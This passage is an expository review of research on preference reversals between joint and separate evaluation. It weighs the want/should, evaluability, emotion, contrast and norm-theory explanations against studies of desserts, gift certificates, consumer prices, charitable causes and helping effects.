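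Hsee and colleagues leave open whether the fairness results come from the want/should difference, from evaluability or from both. Bazerman et al. (1999), in *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation*, likewise set out to integrate three competing explanations rather than choose one.

The two mechanisms could plausibly work together. By comparing the options, the homeowner learns how much equality would cost her, and the need for a reason may have little effect until she knows this. Range information might then produce part of the shift, and the need for a reason the rest.

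### Emotion and deliberation

*Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011), which Bazerman wrote with Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Chia-Jung Tsay, offers a different explanation. Moral problems provoke emotional responses, which bring intuitive judgments of right and wrong. These judgments may be mistaken in ways that slower analysis would catch. The paper recommends that decision makers use joint evaluation to manage these reactions. In a talk, *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions* (2015), Bazerman added that emotions generally affect separate decisions more than joint ones, and that joint evaluation can bring decisions closer to people's long-term preferences.

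Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found a related pattern in hiring and promotion. Evaluators paid more attention to individual performance when they judged candidates jointly, and more to group stereotypes when they judged them separately. The researchers consider this compatible with the distinction between System 1 (fast and intuitive) and System 2 (slow and deliberate) thinking. It is also compatible with evaluability, because an evaluator knows a candidate's gender without comparing anyone but may need a second candidate to tell whether a performance score is good.

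A more basic difficulty is that emotion and reasoning are hard to separate. An applicant resents a colleague's higher salary because she has judged the difference unfair. Comparing options may also involve emotion. Someone may choose the rescue plan that saves more people because she is moved by the thought of those the other plan would leave behind. Bazerman grants that emotions inform judgment in many areas. But if both kinds of choice involve emotion, calling one emotional explains little unless researchers measure the emotion separately.

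The attribute that stirs emotion is also often the one that is easy to evaluate. In Hsee's experiment on salaries, people who saw one offer liked a salary that rose each year. Hsee and colleagues explain that a rising trend makes people happy and a falling one makes them unhappy, whereas the total amount is hard to judge alone. Here the feeling makes the trend easy to evaluate. The CD changers help separate emotion from ease of evaluation, since a capacity of 20 discs stirs little emotion but still lost influence in joint evaluation. A reversal therefore doesn't require emotion, although emotion may strengthen it.

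Comparison doesn't reliably improve reasoning either. *The susceptibility of mental accounting principles to evaluation mode effects* reports five studies of well-known errors in how people think about money. Joint evaluation weakened some of them, including the theater ticket problem, in which people are less willing to buy a ticket after losing one than after losing the same amount in cash. It made others worse, including the basketball game problem, which concerns whether people are more willing to travel through a snowstorm to a game if they paid for the ticket. Joint evaluation let people check whether their separate answers made sense, but doing so sometimes moved them further from what an economist would advise.

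The 2011 account also changes which response comparison weakens. In the snack example, the immediate response is an appetite, but in a moral problem it may be a conviction that an act is wrong. Barak Corren et al. (2016) found that people who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was more aversive. Comparison helped them to do what they should if the aversion was only a distraction, but to override a moral objection if it was a sign that the act itself was wrong.

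### Contrast and curvature

The explanations so far treat comparison mostly as a source of reasons or information, but it can also distort how people see the options. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025), a work of philosophy, draws on research about contrast effects, in which one object changes how people perceive another. In Jian's example, a snobbish buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar might not seem expensive enough to him on its own, but it does next to a very cheap Kia, even though he has learned nothing new about the Jaguar. Once he has bought the Jaguar and stopped thinking about the Kia, he may no longer see what he liked about his car.

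A contrast effect could make a should attribute look better or worse, depending on the alternative. The negotiator's half-truth might look respectable beside an outright lie but shabby beside full disclosure. In the simplest cases, evaluability does not depend on the alternative in this way, because seeing a second exam score helps people rank the two correctly whatever the second score is.

Comparison can change the appeal of both options without causing a preference reversal. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc on products that were better or worse than a natural reference point, such as an average model. The better products looked more attractive when people saw them separately, and the worse ones looked more attractive when people saw them together. When people see a good product alone, they compare it only with the reference point,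 and it looks good by comparison. Hsee and colleagues say that differences in evaluability don't cause this result.

People may also calculate value differently in the two modes. Hsee describes this explanation, which Bazerman, Loewenstein and White had already considered for the neighbor dispute. It assumes that people value each amount as a whole when they see one option, but value the difference between the amounts when they see both. It also assumes that each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

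For example, suppose the value of an amount is its square root, for gains and losses alike, and the homeowner's own money counts double. In separate evaluation, the advantage of $600 over $500 is 2 × (√600 − √500), or about 4.3. In joint evaluation, she values the $100 difference directly, at 2 × √100 = 20. The neighbor's extra $200 subtracts √200, or about 14.1, in both modes, because the equal settlement has no gap. The unequal settlement is therefore worth 9.9 less than the equal one in separate evaluation and 5.9 more in joint evaluation. Her preference reverses even though she knows how good each settlement is and never has to justify anything.

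### When a moral attribute is easy to judge alone

The accounts differ most on moral facts that anyone can recognize without a comparison. For example, a hotel chain's buyer who is new to the job might need towels. One supplier charges $4.10 each and has a conviction for dumping dye in a river. The other charges $4.60 and has a clean record. If the buyer sees only the first supplier, she knows that the conviction is bad but not whether $4.10 is cheap.

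Suppose a buyer thinks she should avoid a polluting supplier but is tempted by its low price. The want/should proposition predicts that comparing suppliers will help the clean one, because she would have to justify harming a river to save 50 cents. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that comparison will help the polluter, because she can apply her conviction without comparing but can judge the price only when she sees the other one. The emotion account makes the same prediction as evaluability if her conviction affects her mainly through disgust.

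The two explanations disagree only when the moral fact is easy to judge on its own. If the suppliers differed in grams of dye released per thousand towels, the buyer would have trouble judging either figure alone, so evaluability would also predict that comparison helps the cleaner supplier. If a moral attribute gains weight in joint evaluation, that result therefore supports the want/should proposition over evaluability only if people could already judge the attribute in separate evaluation.

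Researchers could also leave the buyer with one supplier but tell her that hotel towels usually cost between $4 and $5. If evaluability is the cause, she should then give the low price more weight. They could instead ask her to defend her decision to a colleague. This gives her no information about prices, but on the want/should account it should move her toward what she thinks she ought to do.

Lowenthal's voting study closely resembles the towel case. One candidate had a clean record and promised 1,000 new jobs, and the other had a misdemeanor conviction and promised 5,000. The first got better ratings in separate evaluation, but the second won the votes in joint evaluation. A conviction is easy to judge alone, whereas few voters know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for one member of Congress to promise. Hsee and colleagues take the result as evidence for evaluability. It also counts against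 the want/should proposition if a clean record is the should attribute, but it fits both explanations if job creation is the should attribute, as later writers on the proposition assumed. Part of the shift may come from the response scale, because participants gave ratings in separate evaluation and votes in joint evaluation.

*The Effects of Single versus Joint Evaluations on Causal Attributions* (Sytsma, 2019) provides a small piece of evidence in the other direction. Participants rated how much a person had caused an outcome. They tended to give higher ratings when judging two people together than when judging only one, and the increase was larger for someone who had broken a rule about what people ought to do. A broken rule is usually easy to recognize without a comparison, so evaluability alone gives no reason to expect the larger increase. But the participants were judging causes, not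 choosing between options, and Sytsma considers four possible explanations for the pattern.

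## Does comparison make people resist temptation?

Snacks and small luxuries are a fairer test of the want/should proposition than job candidates or politicians, as long as "should" has its prudential meaning. It can be hard to say which of two programmers an employer should choose, or which of two politicians a voter should choose, but few people would have trouble saying whether they should choose a rich cheesecake or a low-fat one.

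### Two cheesecakes

Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, began with an experiment at a restaurant that had recently started serving desserts. One dessert was a cheesecake with Bailey's Irish Cream, cookies and chocolate chips, and the other was a "healthy alternative" with low-fat cream cheese and egg whites. All 25 people in a pretest called the first more hedonic (appealing for pleasure) and the second more utilitarian (practical). On three consecutive Tuesdays, the restaurant offered only the rich cheesecake, only the light one, or both.

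| On the menu | Customers | Ordered the rich cheesecake | Ordered the light cheesecake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich cheesecake only | 86 | 26 (30%) | |
| Light cheesecake only | 83 | | 23 (28%) |
| Both | about 87 | 18 (21%) | 30 (34%) |

The two desserts were about equally popular when offered on separate nights (p = .36) and differed only when they were on the menu together (p = .02). Okada describes this as a reversal, but that would require the rich cheesecake to clearly outsell the light one on the separate nights, and it led by only three orders. Okada's p-values are one-sided, so two-sided values would be twice as large.

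The difference between a reversal and a divergence matters because a diner who sees only one dessert is deciding whether to have dessert, not which one to have. Suppose 25 diners would happily eat either cheesecake but slightly prefer the light one. All 25 order whichever cheesecake is offered alone, and all 25 order the light one when both are offered. The two cheesecakes would then sell equally well on separate nights, and the light one would sell better on the night both were offered, although nobody's preferences had changed. Okada acknowledges that people who eat dessert may simply like the light cheesecake better. A full reversal would be harder to explain this way, because it would also require more diners who would accept only the rich cheesecake than diners who would accept only the light one.

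One detail in the table is weak evidence that comparison has a real effect. If preferences are stable, adding a second dessert can reduce orders of the light cheesecake but can't increase them, because a diner who prefers it to both the rich one and no dessert would also have ordered it alone. Yet its share rose from 28% to 34%, and might have risen further if the kitchen had not run out. With fewer than 90 diners in each group, however, a rise of this size is well within chance.

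Whether the diners showed restraint is also debatable. Fewer than a third ordered dessert on the nights with one cheesecake, but more than half did on the night with two. If skipping dessert was the prudent choice, the longer menu led fewer diners to make it.

### Groceries or a dinner out

Okada's second study was a controlled experiment with 80 students, who took part in four sessions three weeks apart. In one session they rated a $50 certificate for their local supermarket, and in another a $50 certificate for dinner at a restaurant of their choice. They rated how valuable each certificate was and how well off and how happy it would make them, for a total of up to 18 points. The dinner certificate's rating averaged 12.7 points and the grocery certificate's 11.2. In a third session the students chose between the two certificates, and 45 of the 80 (56%) chose the groceries.

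That majority is too small to show that students preferred groceries when they compared the two (p = .13). Comparing each student's ratings with their choice is more informative. Of the 47 students who had rated the dinner higher, 19 (40%) chose the groceries, whereas only 3 of the 19 students who had rated the groceries higher (16%) chose the dinner. Students switched more often toward the groceries, as Okada expected, although the evidence is borderline (one-sided p = .03).

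As in the neighbor dispute, both the evaluation mode and the response scale changed, from rating one certificate to choosing between two. Evaluability, which explains many other reversals, explains little here, because both certificates were worth $50 and a student can judge a dinner or a week's shopping without seeing the other.

### Guilt and the need for a reason

Okada's explanation is that people enjoy pleasures but feel guilty about them, and find them hard to justify because enjoyment is difficult to quantify. A student offered only the dinner can easily find a reason to be pleased with it. When the groceries are also on offer, the dinner looks like a luxury, and choosing it means turning down something she needs. Okada suggests that a red sports car may sell better alone in the showroom than beside a practical family vehicle.

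This resembles the 1998 argument about having to justify a decision, and Hsee's idea of elastic justification. Okada, however, takes the 1998 article's main argument to be that comparing options makes people think harder, which favors the should option because it is better in the long run. She argues that harder thinking can't explain her own result, since neither certificate is better in the long run.

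If she is right, the experiment is less about temptation than it appears. Under the 2008 definition, a want option is worse than the alternative in later periods. A free dinner has no obvious later drawback, apart from the groceries the student gives up. A student who takes the groceries out of guilt may be making the mistake Bitterly and colleagues call hyperopia, and missing a treat that would have done her no harm.

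In the fourth session, Okada tested the explanation by asking students to imagine that a friend was choosing a certificate for them. Of the 80 students, 47 (59%) hoped for the dinner, compared with the 35 who had chosen it for themselves. The students could still see both certificates, so seeing the alternative can't explain the change. In Okada's view, the students no longer needed an excuse because the friend was responsible for the choice.

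Two details weaken this test. The students had earlier said what they would take, but this time they said what they hoped for, which is close to saying what they wanted. Also, of the 47 students who had rated the dinner higher, 14 still hoped the friend would pick the groceries, compared with the 19 who had picked groceries themselves. Much of the mismatch between ratings and choices therefore remained even when the students had little to justify, though some may have changed their minds over the weeks.

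Lu, Liu and Fang (2016), in *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me*, measured guilt directly. They showed 75 undergraduates 11 pairs of products, such as a documentary and a comedy, or fruit and cake. Some students chose for themselves and others for a friend. They indicated which product would make them feel guiltier and which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the practical product) to 9 (the pleasurable one).

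| | Choosing for oneself | Choosing for a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt about the pleasurable product | 5.60 | 4.61 |
| Preference for the pleasurable product | 4.82 | 5.95 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the lower guilt accounts for the stronger preference for pleasures. But in an earlier study with 70 students, they found that people felt about as responsible when choosing for a friend as for themselves. Guilt about a pleasure therefore seems to depend on more than responsibility for the decision, the factor Okada emphasizes. Whether the same person chooses and enjoys the treat may matter more. Okada's students did both when they chose for themselves, but not when a friend chose for them.

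All the students in these two studies saw practical and pleasurable options side by side. The results are good evidence that guilt affects such choices, but they don't show whether a person feels guiltier about cake when fruit is next to it. A more direct test of Okada's account would also measure guilt in separate evaluation.

Okada's remaining two studies also concern justification without varying how many options people saw. She reasoned that people can justify wasting time more easily than wasting money, because they are less sure what time is worth. In one study, 180 students stated how much they would pay, and how long they would work, for each of five products, from a dictionary to a portable CD player. Relative to their own usual exchange rate between hours and dollars, students offered more time for products they saw as pleasures and more money for products they saw as practical.

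The other study surveyed 39 people who had just bought the same camera. Those who saw it as more of a pleasure said they would have traveled 60.5 minutes on average to save $50, and the rest 52.5 minutes. Okada reports this difference as highly significant (t = 5.2), which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of only 0.23 between seeing the camera as a pleasure and travel time in the same sample.

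### The T-shirt experiment

Rucker and Du (2007), in *Promotional frames and consumer decision making*, looked for Okada's pattern in sales promotions and found the opposite. They asked 42 students whether a free gift worth $15 would prompt them to travel 20 miles to buy a $100 pair of jeans. Four groups each read about one gift: a plain T-shirt, a school T-shirt, a designer T-shirt or cash. A fifth group read about all four.

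The plain T-shirt, which students saw as useful but not much fun, got more positive responses alone than in the set (p < .01). The designer T-shirt, which they saw as fun but not very useful, got more positive responses in the set (p < .05). Rucker and Du attribute this to contrast, arguing that a designer shirt looks more special beside a plain one.

Each group had only eight or nine students, so a couple of different answers could have changed either result. Okada's mechanism was also unlikely to have much effect in this setting. The shirts were gifts, and Okada herself notes that people enjoy receiving luxuries they would not buy for themselves. Students in the fifth group also did not have to give up the plain shirt to get the designer one. The experiment is better evidence that contrast can favor the pleasurable option than that guilt never favors the practical one.

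### Prices and choices

Okada's students saw the certificates one at a time when rating them and together when choosing. O'Donnell and Evers (2019), in *Preference Reversals in Willingness to Pay and Choice*, compared choices with prices and found that choices favored pleasurable products. In their experiments, one group chose between a practical product and a pleasurable one, and another stated the most they would pay for each. The product with the higher price counted as the preferred one. Some of the detailed results, from O'Donnell's (2019) *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, appear below, with percentages that leave out people who had no preference.

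| Practical and pleasurable product | Preferred the practical one when naming prices | Preferred the practical one when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Trash bags and ice cream | 86.2% | 27.7% |
| Toilet paper and ice cream | 90.4% | 36.0% |
| Granola bar and chocolate bar | 81.3% | 51.5% |
| Pen and chocolate bar | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Hand sanitizer and chocolate (real products) | 71.4% | 56.0% |

In the hand sanitizer experiment, the participants who named prices each received a dollar they could spend. The researchers drew a price at random and sold the product to anyone who had bid at least that much, so people had a reason to bid what it was worth to them. The gap remained but was smaller than in most of the imaginary purchases.

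People in both groups considered both products, so these results don't contradict the claim that comparison favors the should option. They do rule out the simpler idea that choosing brings out people's practical side, since most people who had to pick between ice cream and trash bags picked the ice cream.

A further experiment separately varied what people were asked and whether they answered by picking a product or giving a number. When online participants considered a can opener and a bar of Dutch chocolate, 90.4% named a higher price for the can opener, and 81.9% picked it when asked which of the two they would pay more for. Only 23.0% chose it over the chocolate, and 21.5% gave it the higher rating when asked how likely they were to choose each product, on a scale from 1 to 9. The responses depended mainly on whether people were thinking about what the products were worth in money or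 which one they would like to have, and little on the form of the answer.

This makes Okada's result look a little stronger, since switching from giving numbers to making choices doesn't by itself seem to make people more practical. But her rating questions asked, among other things, how happy each certificate would make the students, which may have drawn their attention to pleasure. If she had asked for prices, the students might have valued the groceries more in separate evaluation too. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, likewise found that how much people say they like something predicts their choices better than how much they will pay for it.

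O'Donnell and Evers think people choose quickly, by feeling, but have to deliberate to name a price. To test this, they asked some participants to write down one good thing about ice cream and one about trash bags before answering. Among people who chose, the share taking the trash bags rose from 21.4% to 44.2%. Among people who named prices, the share favoring the bags barely changed, from 81% to 83%.

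This is a problem for the want/should proposition, because Milkman and colleagues hold that comparing options forces people to weigh costs and benefits. The participants who chose without writing anything saw both products, but they don't seem to have weighed much until someone prompted them. The products were cheap and familiar, though, and O'Donnell expects the gap between prices and choices to be smaller for expensive purchases such as houses, which people already think about carefully.

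One of O'Donnell's experiments, with 815 participants, also varied evaluation mode while keeping the response scale the same. Some participants priced toilet paper and ice cream side by side, and others priced them on separate pages. The toilet paper, the practical product, did equally well in both formats. When participants didn't see the store prices, 83.9% valued the toilet paper more than the ice cream side by side, and 84.8% did so on separate pages.

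This null result is weaker evidence against an effect of comparison than it looks, because the people who used separate pages priced both products and could remember the first while judging the second. Also, according to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, a later paper on the same measures, naming a price leads people to think of outside standards such as the market price of similar goods. Someone who prices toilet paper alone may already be comparing it with what she usually pays, in which case a second product on the page would add little.

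### Choosing several things for later

In all of these cases, people had to give up the practical option to get the pleasurable one, or at least rank the two. When people choose several things at once, such as films to watch over a week, they can have both. Research on such series of choices is sometimes cited alongside research on joint evaluation, but it addresses a different question.

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied choices between vices, which bring a small benefit now and a large drawback later, and virtues, which do the reverse. As Bitterly and colleagues recount, people picking a film to watch that day were more likely to choose a lowbrow one than people picking a film for several days later. Both groups chose among films of both kinds, so the difference between them was the delay.

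A taste for variety can also lead people to pick more "should" options. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) found that people who choose several items together for future use pick a wider variety than people who choose each item just before using it. A woman who selects three films on Monday might include a documentary because three comedies seem too many, without feeling that she ought to watch it. She may not get round to watching it. In the DVD rental study by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films before returning them.

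Seeing the whole series of choices can also encourage indulgence. Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar found in 2007 that people were more likely to take a want product if they believed the choice was the first of several similar ones than if they believed it was the only one. Bitterly and colleagues suggest that people expect to make up for the indulgence later. The woman with three evenings ahead of her can watch a comedy tonight and promise herself the documentary tomorrow. She can repeat that promise every evening if she picks one film at a time, but if she picks all three on Monday, she has to include the documentary.

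The layout of options can have a similar effect within a single choice. In 2008 Ayelet Fishbach and Ying Zhang argued that healthy and tempting foods seem to compete when people see them apart, as in two separate bowls, and that this favors the healthy food. When the foods are mixed together in one display, they seem to complement each other, and people lean toward having the tempting one now and the healthy one later. People can see both foods in either layout, so both layouts involve joint evaluation, which can therefore favor either food.

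Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, describe a related ambiguity in how people interpret their own good behavior. Someone who has been to the gym may see it as a sign of her commitment to getting fit and eat healthily, or see it as progress and feel entitled to cake.

People can justify an indulgence with an unrelated good deed. In a 2006 experiment by Khan and Dhar, people who had imagined doing something good, such as giving part of a tax rebate to charity, were more likely to choose designer glasses over a cheaper, more practical pair. The effect occurred only if the imagined deed was voluntary. This fits Okada's view that people hold back from pleasures they can't justify, but here imagining a good deed was enough to justify choosing the designer pair, even though people could compare it directly with the practical one.

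## Does comparison change which causes and victims people help?

Someone deciding whether to support farm workers or endangered animals may favor one cause when she considers each alone and the other when she compares them. Temptation plays a smaller part in this decision than in a diner's choice of the light cheesecake, because the diner gives up a pleasure of her own, while the person choosing a cause gains little from either one.

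### Farm workers and Australian mammals

In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) surveyed 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. They described each public problem in a headline and added a sentence on what might help. One headline reported that skin cancer from sun exposure was common among farm workers, and the proposal was to support free medical checkups. Another reported that hunters had nearly wiped out several Australian mammal species, and the proposal was to contribute to a fund for safe breeding areas.

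Some visitors said how much they would give to each of about ten proposals if they could add a voluntary contribution to their tax return. Kahneman and Ritov told them to consider each problem separately. Other visitors read that the budget would cover only one of two proposals for now and chose between them.

Of the 103 visitors who chose between these two proposals, 72 (70%) picked the checkups. Of the 112 who named contributions, 33 offered more for the checkups, 36 offered more for the mammals, and 43 offered the same for both. Preferences clearly shifted but barely reversed, and the average contribution was higher for the farm workers, at $11.40 against $8.49. Hsee and colleagues later wrote that people would contribute more to the farm workers in joint evaluation and more to the mammals in separate evaluation. This simplifies the original result, because the people who compared the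 two proposals chose one and didn't name an amount for either.

The evidence is stronger across all seven pairs that compare human health, human safety or a threat to the climate with wildlife or scenery. The percentages below exclude people who offered the same amount for both causes in a pair.

| Proposals | Chose the first | Offered more for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing lead paint / protecting elephants | 73% | 54% |
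| Skin cancer checkups / Australian mammals | 70% | 48% |
| Skin cancer checkups / Mediterranean dolphins | 72% | 45% |
| Myeloma research / Florida coral reefs | 55% | 30% |
| Earthquake safety / spotted owls | 50% | 25% |
| Toxic spills / a sharp drop in visibility in national parks | 68% | 40% |
| Carbon dioxide / a mild drop in visibility in national parks | 74% | 48% |

In every pair, the first proposal did better among people who chose between the two, and each shift was statistically significant. In five other pairs, Kahneman and Ritov matched proposals they considered similar in kind, such as fighting a pine disease and replanting Spanish moss. Preferences in those pairs hardly changed.

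As in the neighbor dispute, both the evaluation mode and the response scale differed between the groups. The visitors who named contributions also didn't evaluate the problems entirely separately, because each worked through a list that included both. Kahneman and Ritov attributed the shift mainly to the response scale. They reasoned that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they name a price.

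### Norm theory

Five years later, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, emphasized comparison more. They relied on norm theory, introduced by Kahneman and Dale Miller in 1986, which holds that a person who sees one thing alone judges it against others of its kind that come to mind. Most people would call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small, although the car is far larger, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the car with other cars.

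Features shared by everything in the comparison set don't affect the judgment. Someone reading about a disease on its own compares it with other diseases, and since all of them harm people, that harm doesn't make it stand out. A modest illness then looks minor, while serious damage to a reef looks major next to other ecological problems. When the reader sees both problems together, she notices that only the illness harms people.

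For example, suppose a person rates the importance of health problems between 40 and 100 and that of ecological problems between 0 and 60, on the same scale. She rates an illness 55 and a threat to reefs 45. The illness is only a quarter of the way up the range for health problems, while the threat to reefs is three-quarters of the way up the range for ecological problems. The reefs therefore seem more pressing when she judges each problem within its own range, but the illness comes out ahead when she compares the two directly. This reversal doesn't require her to change her values or to overrule what she wants with what she thinks she should do.

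### Coral reefs and myeloma

To test this, Kahneman and colleagues needed a minor health problem and a major ecological one. They chose a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the elderly, and damage to Asian coral reefs from cyanide fishing. The 1994 survey supports their guess that myeloma among the elderly would seem minor. Visitors offered an average of $17.35 for myeloma research when the headline mentioned young people, but only $8.55 when it mentioned the elderly.

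Participants evaluated one problem before they knew about the other, then saw the second and evaluated it with both in mind. Different people saw each problem first, so half of this design is purely separate evaluation. One group, 100 museum visitors, rated each problem's importance and the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, both from 0 to 6. Another group, 261 jury-eligible residents of Austin, Texas, named an amount to contribute.

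| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance** | | |
| Coral reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Myeloma | 3.24 | 4.26 |
| **Expected satisfaction** | | |
| Coral reefs | 3.54 | 3.24 |
| Myeloma | 2.84 | 4.18 |
| **Contribution** | | |
| Coral reefs | $45 | $59 |
| Myeloma | $69 | $109 |

Among causes seen first, the reefs got higher ratings of importance and satisfaction than myeloma, but the order reversed among causes seen second. Myeloma attracted more money in both positions, and its lead grew from $24 in first position to $50 in second. Because the response scale stayed the same within each comparison, this is better evidence for an effect of evaluation mode than the choice between farm workers and mammals.

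Kahneman and colleagues conclude from the change in contributions that comparison alters the evaluation itself, not just how people use the word "important". Like "big", "important" might depend on the category, so that people who rate a disease alone mean "important for a health problem". Comparison could then change the ratings by changing only what the word means. But a dollar is worth the same whatever the cause, so this would not explain the change in contributions.

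The satisfaction ratings fit poorly with the want/should proposition. In this experiment, satisfaction from giving is the closest measure of a want, and importance is the closest measure of a should. With comparison, expected satisfaction from helping with myeloma rose by 1.34 points, more than its importance, which rose by 1.02. If comparison strengthened only the should self, people might have rated myeloma as more important while still expecting to enjoy helping the reefs more. The same visitors gave both ratings and may have tried to be consistent, but a separate group of 130 Austin residents who rated only satisfaction showed the same pattern.

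Wants and shoulds may not conflict much over causes like these. In the 1994 survey, different groups rated 19 problems for importance and for the satisfaction they expected from giving, and the two rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.85).

Norm theory explains why a preference for helping people might go unnoticed in separate evaluation, but it doesn't explain why people have that preference. A defender of the want/should proposition could say that the preference comes from people's sense of what they ought to do.

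Researchers also can't use norm theory to make a prediction until they know which category a problem brings to mind. In one of the 1994 comparisons, 12 of 57 people (21%) chose myeloma research over saving South American rain forests. Among people who named different contributions for the two causes, 23 of 76 (30%) had offered more for myeloma research. If people put rain forests in the same category as reefs, comparison should have increased support for myeloma research here too. Kahneman and Ritov had grouped the rain forests with health and safety because of their well-known connection to large-scale ecological change, but admitted that this classification was less clear than the others.

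Researchers could test norm theory more directly by changing the category without showing a second problem. For example, they could introduce the coral reefs as one of many calls on public money, alongside hospitals and road safety. The theory predicts that the reefs would then seem less important, even if nobody had to choose between them and a disease. Working through a mixed list doesn't seem to be enough to have this effect, since the visitors who named contributions in 1994 worked through one and still didn't put health first.

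### Denver's air and a better VCR

The Denver experiment compared a public good, cleaner air, with private consumer goods, including a better VCR and a better camera. Participants put higher prices on the better VCR but favored cleaner air when they chose between the two. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) framed the choice in two ways, asking people which improvement they would pay more for and which was more valuable to them.

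Irwin and colleagues offered two explanations, both based on the response scale. The first is that a price may suit a VCR better than clean air, since people are used to seeing price tags on VCRs. The second is that choosing leads people to look for arguments, and they can find "powerful, even noble, arguments" for the environment. This second explanation is close to the 1998 claim that choosing creates a need for justification.

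The fear of looking selfish, the cause Hsee and colleagues proposed, could explain the Denver air-quality result but not the others. Someone choosing between Australian mammals and farm workers gets nothing from either proposal, so there is no selfish choice to avoid. The air-quality experiment is therefore the closest of these studies to a conflict between want and should. But it has another weakness as evidence about comparison, besides the change of response scale. Kahneman and Ritov describe people who preferred cleaner air even when they had named a higher price for the VCR, which implies that the same people had priced both.

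In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic doubt that people always have an existing value for either the price or the choice to reveal. They compare the designer of a valuation survey to an architect, who helps build a value, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers one.

### One victim or several

Comparison can also change how much weight people give to the number of victims. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Kahneman and colleagues report average answers of $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They think people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, whatever the number.

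People pay more attention to numbers when they can compare them. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, describes an experiment on donations to save polar bears. People who saw only one figure would give no more to save 200 bears than to save 100, but people who saw both would give almost twice as much to save 200.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov applied the same idea to appeals for children in 2005. As Erlandsson recounts it, people who read about one identified child donated more than people who read about a group of identified children. When people saw both appeals, they gave equal amounts to each. When they had to choose one appeal, more of them chose the group.

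This result fits the want/should proposition if sympathy for the single child is the "want" and helping more children is the "should." Evaluability also predicts it, because a reader can feel sympathy for one child immediately but may need a comparison to appreciate the size of a group.

The identified-victim effect is a slightly different idea, that people help more when they know who the victim is, for example from a name or photograph. Kogut and Ritov identified every child, so they tested the effect of a victim being alone rather than identified.

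### Seven helping effects

Erlandsson tested the identified-victim effect and six other effects in ten studies, in which 9,187 online participants read about hypothetical medical projects. In separate evaluation, participants rated one project's attractiveness from 0 to 100 and said what share of a budget they would give it. In joint evaluation, they rated two projects and divided money between them. In forced choice, they had to pick one of the two.

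Each effect concerns a group of patients that people might favor, such as children or relatives. Erlandsson tested whether people favored that group when both projects helped the same number of patients, and when the project for that group helped fewer. The table covers the second case. A positive figure means that the project that helped fewer patients got higher ratings.

| Smaller group / larger group | Rating gap, separate evaluation | Rating gap, joint evaluation | Chose the smaller group |
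|---|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 4 patients in need / 6 out of 100 | +29.1 | +16.4 | 46% |
| 1 relative / 3 strangers | +6.8 | −5.0 | 70% |
| 4 fellow citizens / 6 foreigners | −3.1 | −4.4 | 47% |
| 1 identified child / 3 unidentified children | +0.6 | −23.4 | 13% |
| 4 patients now / 6 patients in a year | −1.0 | +9.5 | 80% |
| 4 children or teenagers / 6 adults | −2.1 | −2.6 | 60% |
| 4 patients with healthy habits / 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | −0.7 | −6.5 | 59% |
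| 4 women / 6 men | −3.9 | −7.9 | 31% |

The choice between helping one identified child and three unidentified children fits the want/should proposition best. People who saw only one project rated it about the same whichever it was, but people who saw both strongly preferred to help the three children, and only 13% chose the identified child. In a second study, about adults with COVID-19, 13% again chose the identified patient. Participants apparently didn't think that knowing who a patient was justified leaving two more untreated.

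The preference for saving a high proportion of those in need was strong in separate evaluation and weaker in joint evaluation. Saving all four patients sounds like a success, while saving six out of 100 seems to make little difference. People who compared the projects could see that the larger one saved two more lives, and a slight majority chose it.

Comparison had the opposite effect when some patients needed help now and others would need it in a year. People who saw only one project hardly distinguished between four current patients and six future ones. When people saw both projects, they preferred to help the four, and 80% chose to do so. This result is hard to reconcile with the want/should proposition if people think they should be patient. Bitterly and colleagues classify taking $50 now as a want choice and waiting six months for $100 as a should choice, and a project that helps more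 patients later looks like waiting for the $100. But helping the four now could be the should option for someone who thinks that sick people shouldn't have to wait, or that the future patients might still get help elsewhere.

Comparison doesn't make people impartial, either. When both projects helped six patients, people who saw only one rated it about the same whether the patients were children or adults, fellow citizens or foreigners, women or men. When people had to choose between two projects, 89% favored the children, 85% the fellow citizens and 78% the women. Some of these preferences seem to depend on having to choose. People who saw the projects for women and men side by side rated them almost equally and divided the money almost evenly.

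### How robust is the identified-victim effect?

Erlandsson notes that four papers from 2014 to 2018 questioned the robustness of the identified-victim effect, and the new studies found only limited support for it. When the number of patients was equal, people who saw one project gave higher ratings if the patients were identified: 87.3 against 79.5 for children with cancer, and 70.1 against 60.2 for adults with COVID-19. But they didn't give those projects a significantly larger share of the budget. For the COVID-19 patients, the shares were 32.7% and 33.1%.

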